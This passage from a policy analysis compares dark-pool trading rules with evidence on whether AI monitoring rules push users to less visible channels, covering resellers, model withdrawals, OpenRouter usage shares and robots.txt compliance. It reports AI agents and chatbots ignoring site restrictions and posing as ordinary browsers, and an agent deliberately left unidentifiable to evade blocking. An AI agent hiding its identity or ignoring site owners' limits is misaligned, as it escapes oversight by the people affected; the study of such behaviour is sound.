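*Should we be afraid of the dark?*, a later paper by Foley and Putniņš, argues that the rules removed the more useful kind of dark trading. In that kind, a venue holds hidden buy and sell orders at different prices, such as $10.002 and $10.018, so an investor can buy or sell at once and a dealer can earn the difference. In a midpoint pool, everyone trades at $10.01. Buyers and sellers can't both be waiting there, because they would already have traded. If buyers outnumber sellers, the next buyer has to wait or go to another venue.

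About 60% of Canada's small dark trades used the two-price system before the rule, and afterwards 99.8% took place at the midpoint. Foley and Putniņš estimate that, in moderate amounts, two-price dark trading had narrowed the gap between bids and offers and made prices more efficient. They argue that hidden dealers had forced dealers on lit markets to compete harder. They found no consistent effect from midpoint trading.

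Foley and Putniņš (2014) estimate that the new rules widened the average gap between bid and offer prices by about 5% in Canada and 19% in Australia. But research that ASIC commissioned from Comerton-Forde found no material change in Australia after allowing for volatility and trading activity. Foley and Putniņš used New Zealand shares to allow for general trends, but only 21 were suitable, which is a weak basis for such a large estimate.

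The two teams' results for Canada are closer than they first appear, because Foley and Putniņš also found no significant change in the most liquid shares with a US listing, the kind that Comerton-Forde and colleagues studied. They found wider gaps between buying and selling prices only when they included less heavily traded shares.

### The US Tick Size Pilot

A randomised test doesn't need to borrow a comparison group from another country. In 2012 Congress told the SEC to examine how one-cent price steps affected smaller companies. Some people in the industry believed that such small steps left dealers too little profit to trade these companies' shares. The SEC's two-year Tick Size Pilot, which began in October 2016, covered about 2,400 companies worth no more than $3 billion each. The SEC sorted them by size, share price and trading volume, then drew three test groups of 400 at random:

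- **Control group:** quotes and trades stayed as they were, with one-cent steps.
- **Group 1:** quotes had to be in five-cent steps, but trades could still take place at other prices.
- **Group 2:** trades also had to be in five-cent steps, with an exception for the midpoint.
- **Group 3:** the Group 2 rules applied, plus a trade-at rule.

The trade-at rule barred a venue from filling an order at the best displayed price unless the venue was displaying that price itself. If the best bid was $10.00 and the best offer was $10.05, a dark pool could sell a Group 2 share at $10.05, but not a Group 3 share. It could trade either at the midpoint, $10.025. Dealers could fill retail orders at $10.045 or better, because the pilot exempted retail trades that beat the displayed price by at least half a cent. Block trades were also exempt from the trade-at rule.

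The SEC added the trade-at rule because it thought wider price steps might push trading into dark venues. Exchanges had long wanted to test such a rule. SIFMA, the brokers' trade group, called it a measure to increase exchanges' market share.

*Dark Trading Volume and Market Quality* (Farley, Kelley and Puckett, 2017) compares Group 3 with Group 2. Both groups had five-cent steps, so a difference between them should come from the trade-at rule. Comparing Group 3 with the control group would have mixed the effects of the two changes. A regulator could phase in a logging duty for AI agents in a similar way, so that researchers could separate its effect from that of other rules.

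Farley and colleagues studied 661 shares for four weeks before the pilot and four weeks after it was fully in place. Off-exchange trading in Group 3 fell from 35% to 23% of the value traded, while in Group 2 it rose slightly. The estimated effect is a drop of 12.1 percentage points, or about 34%. Trading costs rose by a similar amount in both groups, so the trade-at rule made no measurable difference to them. There was weak evidence that prices became less efficient.

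These are the most reliable estimates of the three, but they don't give a displacement share. Farley and colleagues counted all off-exchange trading as dark and left out hidden orders on exchanges. Some of the 12 points may therefore be trading that moved from dark pools to hidden orders on exchanges.

### Trading that stayed at the midpoint

Bartlett and McCrary (2020) report in *Subsidizing Liquidity with Wider Ticks* that nearly a third of trading stayed off exchanges despite the trade-at rule. They attribute this to the exception for midpoint trades. Farley and colleagues found a lower share, 23%, but their study covers only the first weeks.

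The five-cent steps made that exception more attractive. An investor who bids $10.00 on an exchange joins a queue behind everyone who bid that price earlier, and has to pay $10.05 to get ahead of it. In a dark pool, the investor may be able to buy at the midpoint, $10.025. Wider steps also make the queues longer, so the pilot gave investors a new reason to trade at the midpoint while the trade-at rule was closing off other dark trades.

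Dealers' reported profits rose by about 40% in shares whose price step was increased fivefold to five cents. That was less than the pilot's supporters might have hoped, and Bartlett and McCrary attribute part of the shortfall to trading that moved to midpoint orders and to exchanges with inverted fees.

### Rules on trades and bans on venues

The European cap left close substitutes for dark pools available, and most of the trading moved to them. Canada and Australia each required a minimum price improvement on small dark trades at every domestic venue, so dealers could not avoid the requirement by switching from one venue to another.

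These rules also changed the cost of dark trading without banning it. Investors who wanted to hide an order could still do so if they accepted the midpoint price. The traders who left were mainly dealers who had earned the spread and retail brokers who had saved on fees. They had little need for secrecy, which helps explain why so much Canadian retail trading returned to lit markets.

A uniform cost on unmonitored agents might sort users in the same way. The furniture importer would probably return to a monitored service if its own server no longer saved money, while a company with something to hide would be more likely to pay the cost. Unmonitored activity could then fall sharply while the regulator still knew little about the most dangerous part of it.

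IIROC could enforce its minimum because every Canadian venue had to report its trades. A uniform burden on self-hosted agents would be much harder to enforce.

| Rule | What it restricted | Measured change | Where the activity went | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU cap, 2018 | Small trades in dark pools | Ended in suspended shares | About 70% to other less visible venues | Blocks |
| Canada, 2012 | Small dark trades with too little price improvement | Dark trading 9.3% to 5.4% | Retail orders almost entirely to lit markets | Large orders |
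| Australia, 2013 | The same | Small dark trades 14.5% to 10.2% | Lit markets and midpoint pools; some to blocks | Blocks, from A$200,000 for most shares |
| US pilot, Group 3 | Trades at the displayed price by venues not displaying it | Off-exchange trading 35% to 23% | Exchanges, possibly including hidden orders there | Midpoint trades, blocks, some retail trades |

Traders made heavy use of the exemptions, both those based on price, such as for trades at the midpoint, and those based on size, such as for Australian block trades. A regulator can therefore more easily predict some displacement by listing the exemptions in a draft rule and asking what it would cost traders to qualify for each.

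Share-trading rules exempt large orders, which encourages traders to combine small ones. A rule for agents would more likely exempt small transactions, which would encourage users to split large ones. If payments of $1,000 or less did not have to be logged, the importer's agent could pay a $5,000 deposit in five parts. ASIC could tell that blocks were shrinking because brokers reported the exempt trades too. If the agent's small payments left no record, the regulator would have no comparable way to detect the splitting.

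## Checking whether AI users move to other providers

The best-documented cases of AI users leaving a channel involve bans and withdrawals, which give people a stronger reason to leave than a logging rule would. If the furniture importer's AI company had to switch off its freight agent, the importer would need a replacement by the next morning, but the importer's managers might never even discuss a rule that only required the company to log what the agent did. The number of people who leave after a ban therefore probably overestimates how many would leave because of a logging rule.

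The same may not be true of the displacement share. Somebody who loses one AI service can go to any other, including one that keeps logs. But if every hosted provider has to keep logs, the customers who leave are the ones who object to logs, and switching to another hosted provider doesn't help them. A logging rule might therefore drive out far fewer users than a ban but send a larger share of them somewhere less visible.

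Anthropic's data retention policy comes closer to a pure recording requirement. When the AI company released its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customers' data, with no opt-out. Claude Marketplaces, a website for users of Anthropic's tools, reports that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of the model because of this policy, while still selling it to customers. Whether that counts as displacement depends on what the employees used instead. Their activity would be just as visible on a rival model with the same retention period, but if they used a model on Microsoft's own servers, only Microsoft would have the records.

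### Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Within weeks, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian software developers' output had fallen by about half for two business days and then recovered. The study compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France.

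That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On a typical day, about 2.4% of the developers who listed an employer or other organisation published one, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and developers who listed no organisation showed no effect on any of the four. Only one of the eight tests was therefore significant. If the tests were independent and the ban had done nothing, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in three.

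*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced that paper, covers more than 36,000 users over four working days on each side of the ban and adds Spain to the comparison group. It finds no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced developers, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, produced slightly more. The proportion of them active on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 23%. One possible explanation is that they were no longer losing time to ChatGPT's wrong answers. Experienced developers did about as much as before but resolved fewer of the problems that users had reported.

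The second paper is more convincing because it has a much larger sample and corrects for having tested many outcomes. The 50% fall is not a sound basis for estimating the cost of a rule for AI agents.

Both papers present the same evidence of evasion. On the first working day after the ban, Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Over the week, these searches averaged 21 points above the expected level. Use of Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, rose by about 9% through unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, but hardly changed through ordinary ones.

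These figures show that some people quickly tried to get around the ban, but not how many succeeded. Google's scale measures interest relative to other searches, and people use Tor for many other reasons. Some developers may have turned to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained available, but Kreitmeir and Raschky did not measure this. Without a count of the users who stopped, switched or evaded the block, the displacement share is almost entirely unknown.

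Italians who evaded the block were still using ChatGPT, so OpenAI still had a record of their conversations even though the Italian regulator lost sight of these users. That record probably placed them in another country. Moving to a private server would have hidden far more of their activity.

### What unofficial resellers deliver

Some developers don't offer their models in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Unofficial resellers sell users there what they describe as the same models, often at a discount. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They began with 92 research projects that used commercial language models, taken from two 2024 conferences, and found that 21 of them (23%) relied on at least one reseller.

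Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where official access is restricted. Many of them could not have bought the official service, so the 23% is weak evidence of how many existing customers would leave a monitored provider because of a logging rule.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the 17 services, checking eight models on each. They sent a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a method that was right 96% of the time on systems whose model they knew. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers best matched a different model from the one advertised. In three more, they matched the right model, but only loosely. Two of the services appeared to supply a small open-weight model as GPT-5, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5. The results don't necessarily apply to the 14 untested services.

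Even when resellers supplied the advertised model, it could perform badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly when the researchers used Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, although the answers appeared to come from the advertised model in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning time to save money. They found no relationship between a reseller's price and the loss of accuracy.

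Dissatisfied buyers have little recourse, because the operators of 15 of the 17 services were individuals who did not properly identify themselves, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four services had closed by the time the researchers finished the paper, leaving their customers to find another one.

This is probably the commercial channel that regulators can see least. If a reseller supplies the real model, the developer's logs show the reseller as the customer, not the person behind the request. If the reseller substitutes another model, the developer named on the product receives no request. An investigator would have to start with the reseller, who may be impossible to find. But a product this unreliable is unlikely to attract many companies that can buy the official one, unless they have very strong reasons to avoid records.

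### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest recent test of where customers go began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 worldwide. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that researchers at Amazon had used the model to get information on how to conduct a cyberattack. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day.

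Anthropic's other models stayed available, as the company said in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). On 26 June the government allowed selected government organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with new safeguards that sent some requests to an older, weaker model.

The best usage figures come from OpenRouter, a platform that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models. It measures usage in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), compiled each company's weekly share of the tokens that users sent to models.

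| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Everyone else | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Many of the new users of GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, had probably been using another Chinese model. In the post's figures, Z.ai gained 6.7 percentage points between the second week and the fourth, while the four other Chinese companies, which also specialise in open-weight models, lost 8.5. The combined share of all five fell from 67.6% to 65.8%. It is therefore doubtful that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost, as the post concludes.

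The timing suggests the same conclusion. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on a Friday. The following Monday, developers sent GLM about 50 billion tokens, down from a daily average of 63 billion earlier in the month. GLM's traffic rose sharply only on Tuesday 16 June, when Z.ai announced a new version, GLM-5.2. Some developers may have spent Monday looking for a replacement, but a popular new model would have attracted users anyway.

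Anthropic's weekly traffic fell only about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the second week to 5.63 trillion in the fourth, while the platform as a whole grew. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the fourth week, roughly a trillion more than it did. That gap overstates the effect of the withdrawal, because the second week included the burst of interest in Fable 5's launch. Anthropic's share was only 1.5 points lower than in the week before the launch.

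Most of Fable 5's users probably went back to Anthropic's older models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that new Anthropic models mainly took users from earlier Anthropic models and had little effect on other companies. It would make sense for users to move back the same way, especially since customers had Fable 5 for only three days and had built little around it.

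Some users appear to have moved to OpenAI, a monitored rival. It gained 1.6 points, which would account for about half of Anthropic's 3.1-point loss if the whole gain came from Anthropic, but we can't tell from market shares which users moved where. The figures for smaller companies also look wrong, since 0.2% is an implausibly small share for the hundreds of other models on the platform in the first week. The figures are good enough to rule out a mass departure from Anthropic on OpenRouter, but not to calculate a displacement share.

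The evidence for the period after Fable 5's return is mostly commentary. On 12 July, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty over access to Fable 5. A week later, Anthropic decided to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions instead of charging separately for all use. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) attributed the decision mainly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, another closed model, and perhaps to a lesser extent from Kimi 3, a Chinese model. By then users had other reasons to leave, including the new safeguards and the planned charges, so the withdrawal doesn't explain all of OpenAI's gains.

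### Open-weight models on OpenRouter

Open-weight models were gaining ground on OpenRouter long before June 2026. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the platform's own study, found that they accounted for about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% of tokens in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Closed models from outside China averaged 70% over the year to November.

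By April 2026, Chinese companies with open-weight models handled more than half of the tokens among OpenRouter's nine largest vendors, according to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). In the first week of June, before the withdrawal, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had only 33%. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data to 15 September, lists seven models from Chinese companies among the ten most used. Those seven had 72% of the top ten's tokens, although a closed OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked first.

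Anyone who measured only from 12 June could easily blame the withdrawal for a trend that was already at least a year old. The same problem arose in measuring Rule 611's effect on off-exchange trading in the United States. As in that case, there is no unaffected group of users to compare with.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Most are developers who chose a platform that makes switching easy, so they probably move more readily than a company with a long contract. OpenRouter warns that its rankings don't describe the whole market, the number of users or the money they spend, and don't include use of a developer's own service. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, open models still account for only a fraction of overall AI use. The rankings also leave out requests that users keep private, which may well include those from the users who most dislike being watched.

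Counting tokens adds another distortion. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed 16,000. If a developer moved 100 such tasks from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2, OpenAI would lose 1.6 million tokens and Z.ai would gain 4.2 million. The total number of tasks would stay the same, but the open-weight share of tokens would rise by more than the share of tasks that moved.

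Use of an open-weight model is still monitored when it goes through OpenRouter. The platform records the time, model, size and billing location of each request, and the company that runs the model may keep more. Whether a switch from Claude to GLM counts as displacement depends on what records these companies keep and for whom. If the importer downloaded the same model and ran the freight agent in its own office, OpenRouter would stop receiving its requests.

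Downloads give only a rough idea of such private use. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion cumulative downloads by August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But a company may download a model dozens of times for testing, or download it once and run it for a year.

### How much of the growth price explains

Chinese open models cost 60–90% less than the leading American ones, according to OpenRouter analysts cited by Fortune. GPT-5.5 charges $5.00 to read a million tokens, while a cheap Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, charges 14 cents. If the importer's agent read ten million tokens a month, switching would save less than $50 a month, which is hardly worth the effort. A software company whose coding agents read ten billion tokens a month would save more than $48,000 a month.

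But price can't be the whole explanation, because the price gap isn't new. Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025 open-weight models were already about 90% cheaper than closed models of similar measured ability, yet had less than 30% of the tokens. OpenRouter's own study reports a slightly higher share, one third. Either way, most use stayed with the far more expensive models, so customers evidently valued something the ability tests didn't capture.

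Estimates of how strongly users respond to price differ more than tenfold. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models across the platform and found that a 10% lower price was associated with 0.5–0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues studied daily price changes among companies hosting the same model and found that a 10% cut raised a host's volume by slightly more than 10%.

Extrapolated to a 90% price cut, the first estimate implies 11–16% more use and the second implies at least ten times as much use, so together they settle little. The first is probably too low, because expensive models tend to be better and people use them despite the price. The second is probably too high for a switch between different models, because changing the host of the same model takes a developer almost no effort.

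The old price gap seems to matter more now that the models are closer in quality. Dataconomy reports that MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 80.2% on a standard coding test, against 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Programming also grew from 11% to more than half of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025, and coding agents use so many tokens that even a small price difference adds up. Some of the growth was temporary or artificial, because developer tools offered MiniMax's model for free in early 2026.

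Price therefore probably explains much of the move to open-weight models, but mainly after those models became good enough for expensive, repetitive work. All of this growth could have happened without a monitoring rule.

Large firms appear to switch models less than the OpenRouter figures suggest. Demirer and colleagues also examined business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The share using more than one model in a given month doubled in two years to about half by mid-2025. But most of those firms still put over 90% of their usage through a single model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than leaving. Many would probably accept a modest logging requirement rather than rebuild their systems around another model.

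### Employees who use prohibited tools

Employees seem to often ignore workplace bans on AI tools. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that Gartner, a research firm, ran between March and May 2025. In 69% of their organisations, the leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

The 69% is a share of organisations, so a company with 10,000 employees counts if its security chief suspects one of them of using a banned tool. The survey also combines suspicion with evidence, and its respondents were responsible for enforcing the bans, so they may miss violations or suspect too many. It doesn't compare these companies with ones that allow the tools. Gartner predicts that more than 40% of companies will have a security or compliance incident from unauthorised AI use by 2030, but this forecast doesn't measure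 how much use the bans displaced.

Suppose the importer banned AI agents and a clerk kept using one through a private account. The importer would no longer have a record of what the clerk shared, but the AI company would. A regulator with access to the AI company's logs could see the activity, though perhaps not that it was for business. The bans that Lewis Silkin found in corporate supply contracts could also lead suppliers to hide their agents from customers while still using a well-known AI provider.

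An employer that wants to keep such use visible can offer an approved tool that is about as good. If it bans the use without offering an alternative, the clerk has to either work more slowly or hide how the work gets done.

### Whether restriction moves risk out of sight

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that when governments restrict AI models without offering "governed alternatives", people turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and providers outside Western regulation. This reduces oversight, Gomes says, without a matching fall in risk. Users who run a model themselves can also remove its safeguards cheaply, although Gomes notes that some closed models have the same weakness if providers let customers retrain them.

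Much of the paper's evidence concerns computer chips. In 2025 the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The case proves that some buyers evade controls, but not what share of them do, because nobody knows how many others gave up, bought weaker chips or rented capacity legally. The paper also cites the spread of software for running models on ordinary computers, but that software would have spread without any restriction.

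The evidence on AI use fits the condition about alternatives better. Researchers in countries without official access turned to resellers whose operators mostly hid their identities, much as Gomes would predict. When Fable 5 disappeared, its users could switch to other Claude models or to OpenAI, and Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell by only about 5%. The two groups differ in many other ways, and Fable 5 was gone for less than three weeks. Still, the comparison supports the narrower claim that people are less likely to turn to obscure providers when a decent monitored service is available.

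The best reply to Gomes is that a restriction can reduce harm even if it pushes some users to unmonitored models, because others give up and those who move may get a worse tool. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a powerful model and its provider stops half, so 50 succeed. The government then withdraws the model. If 60 people give up and 40 move to a weaker, unmonitored model that works for three quarters of them, 30 succeed. The regulator sees none of those 30, but there are 20 fewer successes. About 67 of the 100 would have to move before the withdrawal increased successful misuse. These numbers are invented, but the resellers' poor results suggest that a substitute can be much worse than the original.

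Gomes accepts similar reasoning when defending a different proposal, to build verification into AI chips. Older chips would escape the system for years, but Gomes argues that governance can be effective without covering everything, just as door locks are worth having even though they don't stop every burglar. The same could be said of restricting access. Gomes also concedes that overly detailed rules for the chips could push users towards ungoverned alternatives, so the paper's preferred solution risks displacement too.

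This reply is much weaker for a logging rule, which takes away no capability. Suppose such a rule leads ten of the 100 would-be abusers to move to the weaker model, where 7.5 of them succeed on average. Of the 90 who stay, 45 succeed as before, so total successes rise from 50 to 52.5. To bring the total back to 50, logging would have to prevent about 6% of those 45 successes, either by deterring people or by helping investigators stop them. That seems achievable, but only if somebody reads the logs and acts on them.

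## Checking whether agents stop identifying themselves online

A user can escape some monitoring without changing providers. If the furniture importer's freight agent stopped identifying itself as an agent on shipping companies' websites, the AI company would still log everything, but the shipping companies would take the agent for an ordinary customer. A rule that makes agents identify themselves could lead users to hide their agents in this way if websites turn away the ones that comply.

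Many websites already block AI bots that identify themselves, so there is some evidence on how AI companies respond. Most of these bots are simpler than the freight agent. Some collect text for training models, and others fetch a page to answer a chatbot user's question.

### How a website recognises an agent

A program that requests a web page normally sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program. OpenAI uses the name "ChatGPT-User" when ChatGPT opens a page at a user's request. A program can send a false name, so the name alone is weak evidence of which program made the request.

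A website can check an agent's name against the network addresses that its operator publishes. OpenAI lists the addresses that ChatGPT-User uses, so a visitor using that name from a different address is probably an impostor. A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the operator's published public key.

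All three methods need the operator's cooperation. They can confirm that a visitor really is ChatGPT-User, but they can't detect an agent that claims to be an ordinary browser.

Robots.txt is a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. A shipping company could use it to ask ChatGPT-User to stay away from its price pages while letting Google's search crawler read them. The convention dates from 1994. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) stresses that it isn't legally binding and depends on visitors' goodwill. A site that disallows a visitor in the file is therefore only asking it to stay away, and has to refuse the visitor's requests to block it.

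Few sites single out AI visitors. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), from a company that sells scraping tools, covers the landing pages of 11,100 sites. About 76% of them had a valid robots.txt file, but only 13.7% named an AI crawler in it. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports a similar share, 13.1%, for 668,523 sites in September 2026. Newspapers are far stricter. Two thirds of those in Zyte's sample named at least five crawlers, not necessarily AI ones.

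### TollBit's counts of AI visitors

TollBit, which sells publishers tools for blocking AI visitors or charging them for access, has the longest data series on how AI visitors treat robots.txt. Its 2025 figures come from *State of the Bots* (2025) and Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. For the first half of 2026, TollBit analysed identified bots from 40 operators across 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*.

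| Period | AI visits compared with human visits | Share that ignored robots.txt | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | – | 3.3% | All AI bot requests |
| April–June 2025 | 1 to 50 | 13.26% | All AI bot requests |
| October–December 2025 | 1 to 31 | 30% | All AI bot requests |
| January–June 2026 | 1 to 33 (European sites) | About 15% | Identified page-fetching agents on European sites |

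The share of requests that ignored robots.txt rose about ninefold in a year. The 2026 figure, reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*, counts agents rather than requests, so it doesn't show that the share then halved. If one agent in seven ignored robots.txt but those agents made half of all requests, the figure would be 14% by agent and 50% by request.

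The share of requests that ignore robots.txt can also rise without any agent changing its behaviour. Suppose an agent never obeys robots.txt, and 10% of its visits are to sites that disallow it. TollBit would record a rate of 10%. If more publishers then disallowed the agent, so that 30% of its visits were to sites that disallow it, the rate would triple. Conversely, PPC Land (2026) points out that an agent nobody has named in robots.txt can't break the rule, so a low rate may only mean that the agent is obscure.

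More importantly, an agent can ignore robots.txt while still identifying itself. TollBit can count a visit as a breach only if it recognises the visitor, usually from the name the agent gives. An agent that switched to an ordinary browser's name would probably drop out of the figures. If the agents that most often ignore robots.txt all did this, TollBit's breach rate would fall. The series is good evidence that declared AI visitors increasingly open pages they have been asked to avoid, but we can learn little from it about how many visitors are undeclared.

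TollBit describes agents that look human in a site's records, including those in AI browsers, which run on the user's own computer. It has no count of them. Recorded human visits were falling in mid-2025, and TollBit predicted that they would appear to recover as such agents spread. Those visits rose by 1% in the third quarter and fell by 5% in the fourth, so the prediction had not clearly come true by the end of the year.

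The evidence that blocking increased is weak for a similar reason. TollBit reported that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose 336% in a year, but it inferred this from the refusals and redirections bots received. AI visits had roughly quadrupled relative to human visits since the start of 2025, which would have produced many more refusals even if no site had changed its policy.

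The share of crawler requests that ended in an error such as "forbidden" or "not found" rose from 33.1% in January 2026 to 38.1% in September, according to Cloudflare data compiled in SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026). Deliberate refusals made up 23.8% of requests in September.

TollBit has a commercial interest in alarming publishers, and its customers are not a random sample. It found that AI bots visited the typical European site four times as often as the typical North American one. Digiday reports that neither Cloudflare nor the bot-blocking company DataDome sees such a gap in its own data.

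### Two independent measurements

In early 2025, Kim and colleagues at Duke University ran an experiment on one of the university's websites, using a series of robots.txt files for two weeks each. The strictest version disallowed everything except the file itself for most bots.

ChatGPT-User obeyed that ban in all 1,126 of its recorded requests, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers also obeyed it in all of theirs. But when the file left one section of the site open, only 13% of ChatGPT-User's requests stayed within the rules. Headless browsers, which run without a screen and mostly don't name their operator, complied with the full ban in only 1% of requests.

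*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring concealment. The researchers set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, and gave each visitor different details. One visitor might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said Los Angeles, the researchers could look up which visitor had received that version.

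In March and April 2026, they traced the sources of 18 chatbots this way. Six repeated details that the sites had given only to visitors with ordinary browser names. These included xAI's Grok and Moonshot's Kimi, which appeared to rotate through many names. Ten drew on pages that search engines' crawlers had collected, often crawlers run by another company.

The second route leaves the site's owner with less information, even though it involves no false name. The owner sees a visit from Google's crawler and can't tell that the text will end up in another company's chatbot. To keep the text out, the owner might have to leave Google's search results too. Only some of these arrangements are public, such as Claude's use of Brave's search engine.

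The six chatbots are a third of those traced, but their share of chatbot traffic could be different. The results come from 20 small sites and one location. Seiden and colleagues studied only how chatbots read pages, and an agent that logs in and buys something might identify itself differently.

### Whether an agent acting for a user must obey robots.txt

OpenAI states that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person initiates its visits. It still commits to having its training and search crawlers obey robots.txt. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's documentation also applied the rules to ChatGPT-User until 9 December 2025. TollBit found that 42% of ChatGPT-User's page visits in the last quarter of 2025 were to sites that had disallowed it. The new wording was in place for only the last three weeks of that quarter, so it probably can't explain most of those visits.

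Google similarly says that programs that fetch pages at a user's request generally ignore robots.txt. These include Google-Agent, introduced in March 2026 for agents that run on Google's servers. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and browser, says the same of its user-directed fetcher.

Anthropic says its bots obey robots.txt and don't try to bypass CAPTCHAs. The commitment covers Claude-User, which fetches pages at users' request. Anthropic deals separately with the browsers it hosts under the name Claude-Agent, which Claude uses to carry out tasks.

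The case for ignoring robots.txt is that the agent acts for a person. The importer's clerk could open a shipping company's price page without consulting the file, so an agent that opens the page for the clerk arguably shouldn't have to either. Browsers have always fetched pages for people too.

Site owners reply that the clerk's visit is worth more to them, because a clerk sees the advertisements and might come back, while an agent only takes the information. TollBit found that AI apps sent European publishers one human visit for every 179 visits by AI bots. An agent may also read many more pages than a person would.

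The argument that an agent is only standing in for its user is stronger when the agent makes a purchase from the user's own account than when it reads 40 news articles to answer a question. In either case, obeying robots.txt and identifying itself are separate decisions. Google-Agent ignores the file but gives its name, and Google publishes its IP addresses. For a monitoring rule, that is more useful than an agent that obeys the file under a false name, because an investigator could at least identify Google as the source of Google-Agent's visits.

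### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Before its release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity then declined to give the assistant a name that Amazon could have used to identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if the customer had allowed the assistant into their account. The appeals court suspended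 the order while it considered the case.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the computer fraud law to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

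The court based its reasoning on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the assistant can't operate "wholly independently". A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers.

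The court limited its decision to the facts before it and didn't rule out liability under other laws, as Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports. It sent the case back to the district court, so Amazon could still win. In the meantime, the ruling may give developers a legal reason to run agents through users' own browsers, where they are harder for websites to recognise.

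Amazon wanted to know which of its customers were using an agent, while Perplexity's servers were already receiving the screenshots. If Perplexity kept records, a regulator with access to them could learn more about a purchase made through an agent than Amazon could.

### Whether blocking caused the concealment

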